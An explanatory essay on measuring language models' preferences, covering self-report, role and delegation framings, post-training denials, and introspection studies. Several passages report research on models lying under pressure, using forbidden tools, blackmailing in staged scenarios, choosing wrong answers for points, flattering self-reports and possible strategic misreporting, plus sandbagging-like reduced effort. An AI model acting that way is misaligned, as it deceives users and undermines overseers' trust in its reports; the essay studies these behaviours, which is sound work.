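# Eliciting a language model's preferences: asking the model about itself, or having it choose for someone else

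## What it means to measure a language model's preferences

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Preference elicitation means trying to find out which options the model would choose over others. Researchers either ask the model about itself or have it make choices, sometimes on someone else's behalf, and infer its preferences from those choices. The methods and most of the disputes about them come from economics and psychology.

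Take two condos, one with more floor area and one with higher ceilings. An experimenter can put them to a model in at least three ways:

- "Which of these condos do you prefer?"
- "Choose one of these condos."
- "Imagine you are Macbeth. Which condo would you prefer?"

An answer to "Which do you prefer?" is a self-report. It may be evidence of how the model would choose, but it is also evidence of how the developer trained the model to talk about itself, and many models have learned to reply that they have no preferences. "Choose one" avoids this problem because the model can answer without making any claim about itself, but the pick might reflect what most buyers want, what the user seems to want, or which condo came first in the prompt. The Macbeth prompt asks for a third-party choice in a role framing, where the model picks as a named person. A bare "A" or "B" doesn't show whether that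 choice came from the model's idea of Macbeth, its idea of condo buyers in general, or its own leaning on details the play doesn't address, such as ceilings.

### A disposition to choose

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), a study of how twenty models choose between tasks, treats a preference as a stable disposition to choose one thing over another. This minimal definition is enough for the experiments. "Stable" means roughly that the model makes the same choice when the experimenter repeats the question, swaps the order of the options or changes the wording. This standard can be hard to meet. Several of the twenty models strongly favoured an option because of its position, and the researchers had to subtract that effect before they could rank anything.

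Wang and colleagues adopt this definition, which leaves out feeling, so that they need not settle whether AI systems are conscious or feel pleasure. The philosopher Guala points out in *Preferences* that economists and biologists already talk this way about choosers very unlike people. Laboratory mice that must work for different kinds of water follow a well-defined demand curve, and hermit crabs under electric shock give up a poor shell more readily than a good one. On Guala's account, a preference is a disposition that depends on beliefs and that different mechanisms can produce. He imagines a diner, Tony, who once fell ill after a pepperoni pizza. Tony refuses the next three, first from a gut feeling, then because he remembers the illness and thinks it over, and then out of habit, but his preference is the same each time.

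The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes mentalists, philosophers who hold that preferences are states of mind, so a machine can at most behave in a way that an observer may interpret as preferring. A mentalist can still accept every measurement in this field as a measurement of such behavior. This interpretation doesn't change the results, and it leaves open whether the model feels anything about the options it chooses between.

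The dependence on beliefs matters more in practice. In Guala's example, Tony and Vincent have opposite preferences but go to the same pizzeria. Vincent likes it best, while Tony goes there because he believes his favourite is closed tonight. An observer can infer a preference from a choice only by knowing what the chooser believes. Role framing makes this difficulty central to the experiment, because the model's choice depends partly on its beliefs about Macbeth. Two models with different preferences could pick the same condo because both believe Macbeth wants a large hall.

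### Stated and revealed preference

Economists distinguish stated preference, what people say they want or would choose, from revealed preference, what an observer infers from the choices they make. Revealed preference goes back to Paul Samuelson, who proposed in 1938 to define preference through choice and drop mental states from the theory. In the simplest version, X is at least as good as Y for a person if they pick X from a set that also contains Y. Their choices must also be consistent, so someone who picks X when Y is available should not pick Y and leave X when choosing from another set that contains both.

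Sensible people can break this condition. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a visitor chooses to stay at a friend's house for tea rather than go home. On the next visit, the friend offers tea or cocaine, and the visitor goes home, having learned something about the evening from the offer of cocaine. A prompt also contains information, and a model's choice can change with it for similarly good reasons or for bad ones.

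People's stated preferences differ measurably from the preferences their choices reveal. *Anchors on prices of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* cites a summary of 77 studies by Foster and Burrows, in which the median price that people said they would pay exceeded the price in real trials by as much as 39 percent. A hypothetical answer commits people to nothing, and they also like to give answers that reflect well on them. But the gap can also run the other way. In *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, participants bid more to avoid eating unpleasant foods when the bid was binding than when it was hypothetical. So no standard correction turns stated preferences into revealed ones.

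A real choice also doesn't always show what is good for the chooser. *How Are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears et al., 2008) lists five conditions under which people's choices tend to depart from their interests: passive choice, complexity, limited personal experience, third-party marketing, and choices whose effects are spread over time. Limited personal experience applies to a model choosing a condo, since it has never lived in one.

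*Testing hypothetical bias in a choice experiment* classes choice experiments as a stated-preference method, and in the usual kind people choose among products that they do not buy. By that usage, all three condo prompts elicit stated preferences, because the model does not move into the condo. Writers on language models have used the terms more loosely. Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, first ask a model about a general principle and count the answer as its stated preference. They then give it a concrete case, such as being Peter, who earns $80,000 and must choose between a better-looking partner and a better-paid one, and count the choice as its revealed preference. They compared how often a model endorsed a principle with how often it chose accordingly, and scored the difference from 0 (no difference) to 1 (complete reversal). The average was 0.37 for GPT-4.1 and 0.36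 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, two models from early 2025.

That is a large gap, but it is hard to say which two things differ. The general question paired with Peter's case is whether *people* put looks before money when they choose partners, so the answer is a belief about people. The model's choice in Peter's case may then express a belief about Peter. Wang and colleagues object that the cases are hypothetical and so reveal nothing in the economists' sense. They reserve "reveal" for choices whose result the model then faces, such as having to do the task it picked. Nottingham, a researcher who reviewed the paper, defends forced choices in general but objects to telling a model that it is Peter.

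Wang and colleagues seem right about the word, but the economists' distinction groups "Which do you prefer?" with "Choose one". The difference between these prompts is worth keeping for a language model, because developers train models in how to speak about themselves, and that training may not affect a choice between two condos.

### Who "you" is

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of books, articles, code and conversations. Post-training then adjusts it on dialogues between a user and an assistant, reinforcing helpful and accurate replies, until it behaves as an assistant with a consistent manner. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a chosen set of examples. Developers do it during post-training, and experimenters can do it afterwards to give a model a new preference. The context window is the text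 the model can take into account while it produces an answer. Anything outside it, such as a choice the model made in a separate conversation, can affect the answer only through earlier training.

A persona is a character that the model can speak and choose as. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) illustrate the idea with a story that a pretrained model continues. Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, the model has to keep track of what each of them wants. The three researchers, who work at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, propose that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many such characters, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They say they are unsure how complete this account is.

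If they are broadly right, "you" in "Which condo do you prefer?" refers to the Assistant, and "Imagine you are Macbeth" prompts the same underlying model to play a different character. This raises the questions of whether the two characters share anything when they choose, and whether what they share should be called the model's own preference. Asking the Assistant about condos is also odd because people value goods mostly for what they can do with them. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, how someone ranks wood and bricks depends on whether they want to keep warm or build a shelter. The Assistant has no use for a condo, so a preference between two of them has to rest on something else.

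### Preferences as weights

A single choice is little evidence of a preference, so experimenters want a description that covers many choices. They usually break each option into attributes and give each attribute a weight, a number for how much it counts for or against choosing the option. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) uses weights from −100 to +100, where a negative weight means that the chooser wants less of the attribute. Its experiment with Macbeth and 99 other choosers is the main example of the third-party method.

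With two attributes the arithmetic is short. Put floor area and ceiling height each on a scale from 0, the lowest value on offer, to 1, the highest, so that square metres and centimetres become comparable. The score of a condo is then

score = (weight of area × area) + (weight of height × height),

and the chooser takes the condo with the higher score.

| | Area | Height | Score if area weighs 80, height 40 | Score if area weighs 40, height 80 |
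|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condo A | 0.75 | 0.10 | 64 | 38 |
| Condo B | 0.25 | 0.60 | 44 | 58 |

The first chooser takes A and the second takes B. We can also work in the other direction and infer the weights from the choices. A leads by 0.5 on area and trails by 0.5 on ceiling height, so a chooser who takes A gives area more weight than height, but this choice doesn't show how much more. Suppose condo C leads condo D by 0.2 on area and trails it by 0.6 on height, and the same chooser takes D. Then area weighs less than three times as much as height. Together, the two choices place the ratio of the area weight to the height weight between one and three, and more pairs would narrow that range. They don't show the absolute size of the weights, because doubling both would change none of these choices.

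Adding the terms up assumes, implausibly, that the value of a high ceiling does not depend on the size of the room. Giving each option a single score also rules out circular preferences, which choosers can have. Guala describes a car buyer who saves effort by taking whichever of two cars wins on more of comfort, speed and price, and who ends up preferring X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. No set of weights reproduces those preferences, though the buyer's habit may be stable. More fundamentally, Robert Nozick held that reasons have no weights until the act of deciding assigns them. If a model works like that, the fitted weights summarize its choices, and there may have been no weights inside it beforehand for it to report.

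### Three aims

Researchers use these tools for three purposes that are easy to run together.

One purpose is to test whether a model can describe how it chooses. Safety auditors, who check models for dangerous tendencies, care about this most. Plunkett and colleagues hope that models trained to report their own decision processes accurately would also report factors such as a power-seeking motive, including in areas where nobody can check the report from outside. To test a model's reports, an experimenter needs to know the right answer in advance. Plunkett and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their models on choices that followed random weights for attributes such as size and ceiling height. A model was as likely to learn to favour small condos with low ceilings as large ones with high ceilings, so it could not infer the answer from common sense about buyers. Because this training overrode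 what the model favoured before, the resulting choices are nearly useless for learning about those earlier preferences.

People who let a model shop, book or trade for them have a different aim, which is to predict what it will choose. They can do this with a good statistical fit to its past choices, without the model describing itself. A model can also predict its own answer correctly without any insight into its reasons. As Plunkett and colleagues note of earlier work by Binder and colleagues (2024), the model could simply compute the answer and then report it. Circular preferences are a practical danger when people delegate decisions. A collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a dealer ten cents for each swap, indefinitely, and a model with a client's money could do the same. Wang and colleagues found such cycles less often in more capable models. They also worry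 that a model may steer a conversation towards tasks it prefers, or put less effort into others.

The remaining aim is to find the model's native preferences, those it shows without the experimenter fine-tuning it on them. Preferences the developer instilled in post-training still count as native. Researchers on AI welfare, who ask whether an AI system's interests could matter morally, want to find these preferences because on some theories a being's good consists in getting what it prefers. Few philosophers hold that satisfying any preference at all contributes to a being's good, so even a perfect measurement of a mere disposition to choose would not settle the question. A measurement good enough for the other aims may also reveal nothing about native preferences. For example, an experimenter might correctly predict every condo a model picks when playing Macbeth, and the model might accurately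 report the weights it used to choose, even though both the picks and the report depend only on what the model believes about Macbeth.

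## Judging whether post-training has distorted self-report

A model asked which of two condos it prefers may reply, "As an AI, I have no preferences." Post-training can produce this reply whether or not it is true, because the developer reinforces some wordings over others and usually doesn't compare them with what the model chooses. A model can therefore learn to deny having preferences while picking the larger condo every time.

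### How post-training can produce a denial

A model fresh from pretraining is more likely to claim too much, because it has learned to continue text written mostly by people, who often say what they like and want. Perez and Long (2023), in *Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports*, argue that if a language model outputs "I want a glass of water", this is little reason to believe that it wants water, because its training data contain so many similar human sentences. Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025), in *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, cite an experiment in which models with 52 billion parameters agreed with statements such as "I have phenomenal consciousness" with a consistency of 80 to 95 percent. This held for a purely pretrained model as well as for fine-tuned ones.

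Post-training can reverse this tendency in several steps. The developer usually begins with demonstrations, which are example dialogues that the model learns to reproduce. If some of them show a user asking about favourites and an assistant replying that it is a language model without personal preferences, the model becomes more likely to give that reply to such questions. The effect also spreads to similar questions, so the model may say the same about condos even if no demonstration mentioned them.

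In the next stage, the model produces two replies to the same question and a person marks the better one. The developer uses many such ratings to train a reward model, a second model that predicts which reply a rater would favour, and then adjusts the language model towards replies that score well. Raters might favour the disclaimer only slightly, perhaps because a chatbot with a favourite condo seems odd to them. The reward model learns this slight preference, and further training can make the language model give the disclaimer nearly every time. Perez and Long point out that raters can push in either direction, since some may reward claims of feeling and desire.

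Developers also write guidelines on how the assistant should behave, which they can use to write demonstrations, instruct raters or score replies automatically. Anthropic concedes that these guidelines can't cover every situation, so a rule about consciousness might also affect answers about preferences, such as preferences between condos. This matters because most of the public evidence is about consciousness. Berg and colleagues say that developers explicitly fine-tune most frontier models to disclaim it. It is plausible that developers also train models to deny having preferences, but this is less well documented.

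### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models

The October edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes the assistant as "fundamentally a tool designed to empower users and developers". OpenAI trains its models to follow the document, though it says its production models don't yet fully do so. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents the Spec as a formal framework for model behaviour, and OpenAI adds that stating the intended behaviour clearly gives it something to train towards and evaluate against.

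Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution*, which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) say plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes how Claude behaves. It takes a different view of what the assistant is. As Fortune (2026) reported, Anthropic acknowledges in it that Claude might have some kind of consciousness or moral status, and wants neither to overstate nor to dismiss that possibility. Anthropic also says it cares about Claude's "psychological security, sense of self, and well-being", partly for Claude's sake and partly because these may affect Claude's judgment and safety.

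Neither passage specifies what a model should say about condos, but someone writing demonstrations for a "tool" would probably find a flat denial natural, while someone working from Anthropic's text might have the assistant say it isn't sure. Berg and colleagues found this difference in replies they collected from 2024 and 2025 models. Under ordinary prompting, GPT-4.1 answered "I do not possess consciousness", and Claude 4 Opus said of its own experience "I genuinely don't know." The hedged answer isn't better evidence, though it sounds more candid, because a developer can train a model to say "I don't know" just as easily as "no".

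Developers also change their guidelines. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update of 18 August 2026 added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and removed outdated guidance for pre-reasoning models. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 was also a new document. Two models released a year apart by the same developer could therefore describe themselves differently even if they make the same choices between condos. Anyone who compares self-reports across models needs to record the version and the date.

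### Four explanations of "I have no preferences"

A denial has at least four possible explanations. They predict different results if the experimenter tests the model's choices and then finds a way to remove the pressure to deny.

| Explanation | Choices between options | Reports once the pressure to deny is gone |
|---|---|---|
| The denial is true | Change with the order and wording of the options | The model may name a favourite, but its choices don't follow it |
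| Training suppresses the report | Stable | Match the choices, and do so better than an outsider's guess |
| Training changed the preference too | Differ from those the model made before post-training | Match the new choices, if a preference is left to report |
| The model cannot tell | Stable | Match the choices no better than an outsider's guess |

Checking repeated choices is the easiest of these tests. If a model picks the larger condo however the options are ordered and worded, its denial that it has a preference is false in the minimal sense of "preference", though a mentalist, who takes preferences to be mental states, could still call the denial true.

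Post-training may have removed an earlier preference, which would make the model's denial true now, or replaced it with another. To find out whether the preference changed, the experimenter needs a copy of the model from before post-training, which only the developer has for closed models. Even with a copy, the comparison is difficult because the earlier model doesn't yet have a settled Assistant character and may choose as whatever character the prompt suggests.

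It is hardest to tell whether training has suppressed a model's report or the model is unable to give one, because in both cases its choices are stable and its denial of a preference is false. The table includes an outsider's guess because a model can be right about itself through common sense. Most buyers want more space, so a model that says it prefers the larger condo may be describing buyers. More than one explanation can also apply, as when training suppresses reports in a model that couldn't have given accurate ones anyway.

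### Replacing "you" with "capable AI agents in general"

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured how often models do certain things and asked the models to predict those rates. To get the outsider's guess, they also asked the same questions about AI agents in general. They tested nine models. Six are small or mid-sized, and the other three (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) each count twice among the twelve entries, once with step-by-step reasoning before the answer and once without.

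The nine evaluations cover quite different behaviours:

- favouring some demographic groups in decisions such as loans and parole
- answering exam questions correctly
- abandoning a correct answer when the user objects
- choosing a wrong exam answer because it carries more points
- using a forbidden tool under pressure
- lying under pressure
- breaking company policy as an airline's customer-service agent
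- handing the airline's customer over to a human
- blackmail, leaking secrets or letting someone die in staged scenarios

Each evaluation has several conditions. In the test where the user objects, for example, each condition is an exam subject, and the measured rate is how often the model gives up a correct answer in that subject. The experimenters describe the situation to the model and ask in how many "out of 100 situations like this" it would behave that way. They then compute the correlation r between predicted and measured rates across conditions, which is 1 if the predictions rise and fall exactly in line with the behaviour and 0 if there is no linear relation. A model that gives the same answer for every condition also scores 0. Llama 3.3 70B did this in Blandfort and Pawar's illustrated example, predicting that it would never give up a correct answer in any subject.

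| Information given to the model | r when asked about itself | r when asked about AI agents in general |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | +0.04 | +0.16 |
| The exact test items | +0.24 | +0.28 |

Self-report from a description alone was almost useless. Seeing the exact items helped, but asking the model about itself did not. The difference between the two questions in the second row is small enough to be noise (95 percent interval −0.10 to +0.03). Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behaviour better, at +0.35, than its own answers did. The best predictor, at +0.53, was the average measured behaviour of the other models, which doesn't involve asking the model anything.

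This would mean little if all the models behaved alike, since no model would have anything distinctive to report about itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimate how much of the reliable variation is specific to each model. The share is only about 4 percent for exam accuracy, where models find the same subjects hard, but up to about 97 percent for breaking airline policy. A model's failure to predict its own behavior on the airline test is therefore more informative in principle, although the model saw only the opening of a long interaction and may have been bad at forecasting the rest. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, the larger models' self-reports were no more accurate than the smaller models', but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest improvement.

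Asking models about "you" did change the rates they predicted. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, models put their own rate 0.15 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, than the rate for agents in general. The gap was 0.09 when they could see the exact items. For exam accuracy, where a high rate is good, asking about "you" raised the prediction, so both shifts flatter the model. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results and call it descriptive, but it is the closest the study comes to measuring a trained tendency to deny.

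Part of the gap may come from how models interpret the question. In a follow-up with the six smaller models, 72 percent of answers about "you" were exactly 0, against 49 percent for the published question about agents in general. "Would you cave?" tends to produce a statement of policy ("I would not"), whereas the general question produces an estimate of frequency. A model can state a policy without hiding anything, just as a person who says "I don't snack" may mean that they intend not to.

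Misunderstanding doesn't explain everything. When the experimenters explained that the exam test measured how often a model picks a wrong answer for points, one Gemini model's average prediction of its own rate fell from 0.75 to 0, and a DeepSeek model's fell from 0.44 to 0.08. These models could give graded answers but stopped once the prompt named the behaviour as misconduct, which looks like suppression. The drop doesn't show whether the graded answers contained anything specific to the model.

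### The list experiment

Survey researchers use list experiments for questions that people may not answer honestly. Half the respondents see a list of, for example, four harmless behaviours and report only how many apply to them. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as drug use. If the first group averages 1.8 and the second 2.1, about 30 percent of the second group have used drugs. No individual has admitted it, because a respondent who answers "two" could mean any two items on the list.

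Blandfort and Pawar adapted this method for six smaller models and four evaluations: caving to the user, choosing wrong answers for points, using a forbidden tool and breaking airline policy. They repeatedly asked each model for counts from lists with and without the behaviour in question, and took the difference as the model's estimate of how often it showed that behaviour. These estimates had a correlation of 0.00 with the measured rates (95 percent interval −0.09 to +0.10).

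The result is evidence against simple suppression, in which a model has usable information about how often it caves and training blocks only incriminating statements. Counts aren't incriminating, so they should have reflected this information, but they didn't. The models seem to have had little of it to suppress, at least in a form that this kind of question could elicit.

This inference depends on the models treating a count as deniable. People understand why a count protects them. A model might leave the harmful item out of every count, which would mean training has affected more than the final wording. Blandfort and Pawar also ran the experiment only on the data they used for choosing prompts, and did not run it on the larger models.

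Their other attempts gave mixed results. A prompt that used slang and remarked that models do this all the time stopped Llama 4 Maverick from always answering zero on the forbidden-tool test, and its new answers had a correlation of +0.47. The same prompt didn't work on the other models. Across the different wordings, pushing models towards more nonzero answers consistently lowered the correlation. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that suppression is "real but local" and that removing it does not restore self-knowledge, but they accept that they can't fully rule out strategic misreporting.

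Models seem to misreport these behaviours because they can't tell what they would do, rather than because they won't say, and their reports are also biased in their own favour. This conclusion is about what models do under pressure, so it doesn't necessarily apply to their preferences about condos.

### Training models to report on themselves

Perez and Long hoped that training could also correct distorted self-reports. They proposed training models on many questions about themselves with known answers, while limiting the training that biases what models say about their feelings. A model that learned to answer from its internal states might then do the same for questions about pain or desire, where nobody knows the answer. They suggested checking whether such reports stay consistent across contexts and between similar models, whether they persist when the model is given contrary evidence,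 and whether relevant internal states help cause them. They weren't confident that any of this would work.

Blandfort and Pawar have since tested part of this idea by fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B on 30,000 examples in which it had to predict a property of its own next reply, such as the second word. Its accuracy on new categories of prompt rose from 45.8 to 73.6 percent, but its descriptions of its general tendencies hardly improved, with the correlation moving from +0.18 to +0.19. Three other models showed a similar pattern. Predicting a single reply seems to be a different skill from knowing how one usually behaves.

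Models trained instead on records of their own behaviour did learn to predict that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so a model could end up partly describing how it behaved before the training. These results are evidence against broad generalization from narrow training, but weaker evidence against Perez and Long's full proposal, which called for a much wider range of questions.

Blandfort and Pawar predicted rates of behaviour, and none of their nine evaluations measured a taste. Most of the behaviours reflect badly on a model, and a liking for high ceilings does not, so there is no reason to expect the same gap of 0.15 for preferences about condos. Training would discourage models from claiming any taste, whichever option it favoured. The models might also know more about their tastes than about how often they give in.

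One of the study's hypotheses gives some reason to doubt that. A model generates text one piece at a time, with a pass through its network for each piece. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that during a pass the network represents the coming reply but never a rate that holds across many situations, so the model has no representation of that rate to draw on. A preference is also a pattern across many choices. If the hypothesis is right, a model might correctly report which of two condos it is about to pick but be unable to say how much it cares about ceilings in general. This would not settle whether its accurate reports about upcoming choices come from introspection.

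### Getting models to stop denying experience

Berg and colleagues tried to change what models say about experience. They told seven models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families to focus on the act of focusing and to keep feeding their output back into their input. They then asked, "what, if anything, is the direct subjective experience?" A language model judged whether the answer claimed an experience. They ran 50 trials per model with this prompt and 50 with each of three controls: writing a history of Rome, generating ideas about consciousness, and answering the final question with no preparation.

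After the focusing prompt, five models claimed to have an experience in every trial, Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 percent of trials, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 66 percent. In the controls, six of the seven models almost never did. The exception was Claude 4 Opus, which claimed an experience in every trial without preparation but in only 22 percent of the trials that first raised the topic of consciousness. Berg and colleagues think that explicitly mentioning consciousness triggers the disclaimer it was trained to give.

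Berg and colleagues also intervened inside Llama 3.3 70B. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, some of which correspond to recognizable concepts. They turned features related to deception and roleplay up or down while the model wrote. After the focusing prompt, they asked the model whether it was conscious. It answered yes in 96 percent of trials with the features turned down and in 16 percent with them turned up.

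If the model's claims of experience were an act put on for the user, turning down its deception features should make them less common, but they became more common. Berg and colleagues therefore suggest that models may be roleplaying when they *deny* experience. They also report that the model scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, with the features turned down (0.44) than with them turned up (0.20). But neither score comes from the unmodified model, and much of the difference could come from damage done by turning the features up. The results also don't show that the claims are accurate. As Berg and colleagues acknowledge, a model could draw on human descriptions of experience without internally representing this as roleplay, and turning the features down might weaken the trained denial without revealing any experience.

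The experiment shows that denials of experience depend heavily on the prompt, so a single denial is weak evidence of a fixed fact about the model. It gives less support to the idea that an ordinary denial hides something. When Berg and colleagues turned the same features up or down after the three control prompts, Llama claimed no experience either way. A question like "Which condo do you prefer?" is much closer to those prompts than to a long exercise in which the model focuses on its own focus.

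A model could also have preferences without experiences, or experiences without any preference about condos. But reports of preferences are easier to study, because an experimenter can check them against the model's choices. Blandfort and Pawar compared their models' answers with measured rates and found that most of the extra admissions they obtained were uninformative. Berg and colleagues had no comparable measure of experience. To use their method on preferences, an experimenter would have to get the model to stop denying that it has preferences, ask how much it values area and ceiling height, and compare the answer with the weights its choices imply.

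## Choosing whom the model decides for

A model that denies having preferences can still pick a condo for Macbeth, because the question is not about the model. Plunkett and colleagues based their experiment on choices like this. Their standing instruction to the model was "Your job is to make hypothetical decisions on behalf of different people or characters." The question then began with "Imagine you are Jason Bourne" and asked which of two central vacuum systems "you" would prefer. The instruction is a delegation framing, in which the model decides for somebody else, but "Imagine you are" is a role framing, in which it answers as that person. Mixing the two framings probably did little harm to their experiment, but it matters to anyone who wants to know whose preference the answer expresses.

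### Why the experiment used characters

The researchers later gave two reasons for using characters, one of which was to keep the choice contexts apart. Each model had to learn 100 sets of random weights, and some products share attributes. Noise, for example, matters for both a vacuum system and a condo. If noise has a large weight in one case and a small weight in the other, a character's name gives the model an extra cue about which weights to use.

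The other reason was to avoid a conflict with any post-training that taught the model to deny having preferences. Without characters, fine-tuning would reward the model for answering "A" when asked what it prefers, though earlier training may have rewarded "I have no preferences". Enough examples might overcome the denial, but if the model then reported its weights poorly, it would be hard to tell whether it didn't know them or was falling back on the denial. With characters, the model can say that suction power mattered a great deal to Jason Bourne without contradicting anything it learned to say about itself.

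Some evidence suggests that changing the frame can get around a denial. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) follows OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, through its training. Before post-training, the model could already play a chatbot that denies experience if a story called for one. Fine-tuning on demonstrations then made it about 200 times more likely to complete "As an AI language model, I don't have" with a term for inner experience. Later training suppressed most of the remaining claims to experience, but the model's answers still depended on the frame after both stages. On one test item, which included an instruction to set its guidelines aside, the model made the tested assertion 12 percent of the time after the demonstrations and 76 percent of the time after post-training was complete. Setting guidelines aside is different from playing Jason Bourne, and the model is tiny, so this evidence only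 makes the researchers' second reason plausible.

They also say that the characters aren't critical. They report similar results from similar, later experiments in which they told the model how to make its own choices. But they give this work only one sentence and no figures, so it is hard to judge how similar the results were. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) again used characters, such as Gregor Samsa choosing between washing machines.

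Even if the results without characters were nearly identical, they would apply only to instilled preferences. Fine-tuning can give a model a preference that holds whichever name is in the prompt, and it may also weaken the model's denial of having preferences. For a model without this fine-tuning, removing Macbeth from the prompt could change what it picks and whether it answers.

The characters also affect what the model has to report. Plunkett and colleagues asked "how heavily you believe you weighted" each attribute, where "you" could mean the model or Jason Bourne. Atkinson and colleagues say they ask for the preferences the character would have. A model can answer that question correctly by stating a fact about Gregor Samsa, without treating the preference as its own.

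### Asking people about other people

Market researchers asked people about third parties long before language models existed, because people are less candid about themselves. In *Projective Techniques in Marketing Research* (1950), the psychologist Mason Haire studied why some American women avoided instant coffee. When interviewers asked directly, most of those who disliked it blamed the flavour. Haire showed one group a shopping list that included Nescafé instant coffee, and another group the same list with ground coffee instead. He asked both groups to describe the woman who had written the list. Nearly half of those who saw Nescafé called her lazy, compared with 4 percent of those who saw ground coffee.

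Fisher (1993), in *Social Desirability Bias and the Validity of Indirect Questioning*, tested this approach in three studies. Asking people to answer from someone else's point of view reduced the bias on subjects where they wanted to look good. It made no significant difference on neutral subjects, as we would expect if indirect questioning removes only the effect of wanting to look good.

A person who wants to look good shifts the answer in a particular direction, such as towards ground coffee, but a model trained to deny having preferences would avoid answering, whichever condo it favoured. It would do so even on a subject that is neutral for people, such as ceiling height. An indirect question would therefore be useful mainly for getting the model to answer at all, and it might help even on subjects where Fisher found no effect in people.

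Psychologists have also tried indirect measures on models. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, gave word-association tasks to widely used models that disclaim having a self. The models overwhelmingly paired positive attributes with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than with those of competitors. These tasks don't require the model to state a preference, so its denials are unlikely to affect the results. But a model could learn such associations from text without them affecting its choices.

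### Projection and prediction

An answer about other people helps only if it reflects some of the respondent's own attitude. Psychologists call this projection, and there is good evidence for it in people. Haire looked in women's kitchens and found that the women who kept instant coffee described the Nescafé shopper more kindly. Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, asked students to walk around campus wearing a large advertising board. Those who agreed thought about 60 percent of other students would agree, while those who refused said about a third.

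These estimates could still be ordinary predictions. Robyn Dawes argued in *Statistical Criteria for Establishing a Truly False Consensus Effect* (1989) that people can sensibly treat their own choice as evidence about others, because they belong to the same group. Suppose a student has no idea how many people would wear the board, and considers every share from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. If she then learns that *k* out of *n* students would do it, her best estimate of the share is

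(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 2).

Her own choice gives her a sample of one. Her estimate is 2/3 if she would wear the board and 1/3 if she wouldn't. These figures are close to what the two groups of students said, even though the calculation assumes that she has no wish to hide anything and makes no error.

A student's prediction about others reveals her own choice because she has so little other evidence. If she already knew what 1,000 other students had chosen, her own choice would change her estimate by only about 0.1 percentage points. A language model isn't a condo buyer, and it has been trained on a great deal of text about what buyers want. If it predicts well, it has little need to draw on any preference of its own, so its answer about a typical buyer might not reflect one. It could still project its own preferences onto the buyer if, for example, the same internal process produced both its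 choices and its predictions. The evidence from people doesn't settle this, so it has to be tested in models.

Some economists use models to study people's preferences rather than the model's own. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to study preferences over features of a life, such as income, longevity and working conditions. The paper suggests that a model may reveal human preferences because it learned from so much human writing. If so, a model's preference for a well-paid job could be good evidence about Americans but very little evidence about the model.

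### Choosing on another person's behalf

People also have to make real choices for others, for example when a patient can no longer speak. *The Accuracy of Surrogate Decision Makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed studies in which patients' representatives, often relatives, predicted which treatments the patient would want. The representatives were right 68 percent of the time. *Projection in Surrogate Decisions About Life-Sustaining Medical Treatments* (Fagerlin, Ditto and colleagues, 2001) found that such predictions were closer to the predictor's own wishes than to the patient's.

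These studies are probably the best human evidence that a choice made for someone else can reveal the chooser's own preferences. Participants were trying to set their own wishes aside, but those wishes still affected their answers. However, they could imagine needing the treatment themselves, and many probably had firm views about it. A model choosing a condo for someone else has never needed one, so it may have no comparable view to project.

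People also choose for others by somewhat different standards. Kray and Gonzalez (1999), in *Differential Weighting in Choice Versus Advice*, found that people giving advice put more weight on the most important attribute than people deciding for themselves. Someone who weighs floor area twice as heavily as ceiling height when choosing for herself might weigh it three times as heavily when choosing for a friend. If models do the same, an experimenter who has a model choose for someone else could correctly find that it favours floor area but misjudge how strongly.

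How concretely the chooser pictures the other person also matters. In *A Fundamental Prediction Error* (1997), Hsee and Weber found that people expected others to take more risks than they would themselves when the other person was abstract, but not when they had a vivid, particular person in mind. They suggested that people extend their own feelings about risk more readily to a particular person than to an abstract one. This explanation may not carry over to a model, but "Macbeth" and "a typical buyer" are different enough that an experimenter shouldn't treat them as interchangeable.

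### One condo question in four forms

Suppose condo A has 95 square metres of floor area and ceilings 2.4 metres high, while condo B has 75 square metres and ceilings 3 metres high. An experimenter could ask a model to choose between them in these ways:

- **First-person choice:** "Choose the condo you would rather live in."
- **Role framing:** "Imagine you are Macbeth. Which condo would you prefer?"
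- **Delegation framing:** "Choose one of these condos for my sister. She can afford either."
- **Prediction framing:** "Which of these condos would a typical buyer choose?"

| Framing | What it avoids | What it adds | Which aim it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-person choice | Beliefs about a named person or client | Trained denial, and an imagined life in which the model needs a condo | Finding native preferences |
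| Role | A claim by the assistant about itself | Beliefs about Macbeth | Testing whether the model can describe how it chooses, if the experimenter has instilled the weights |
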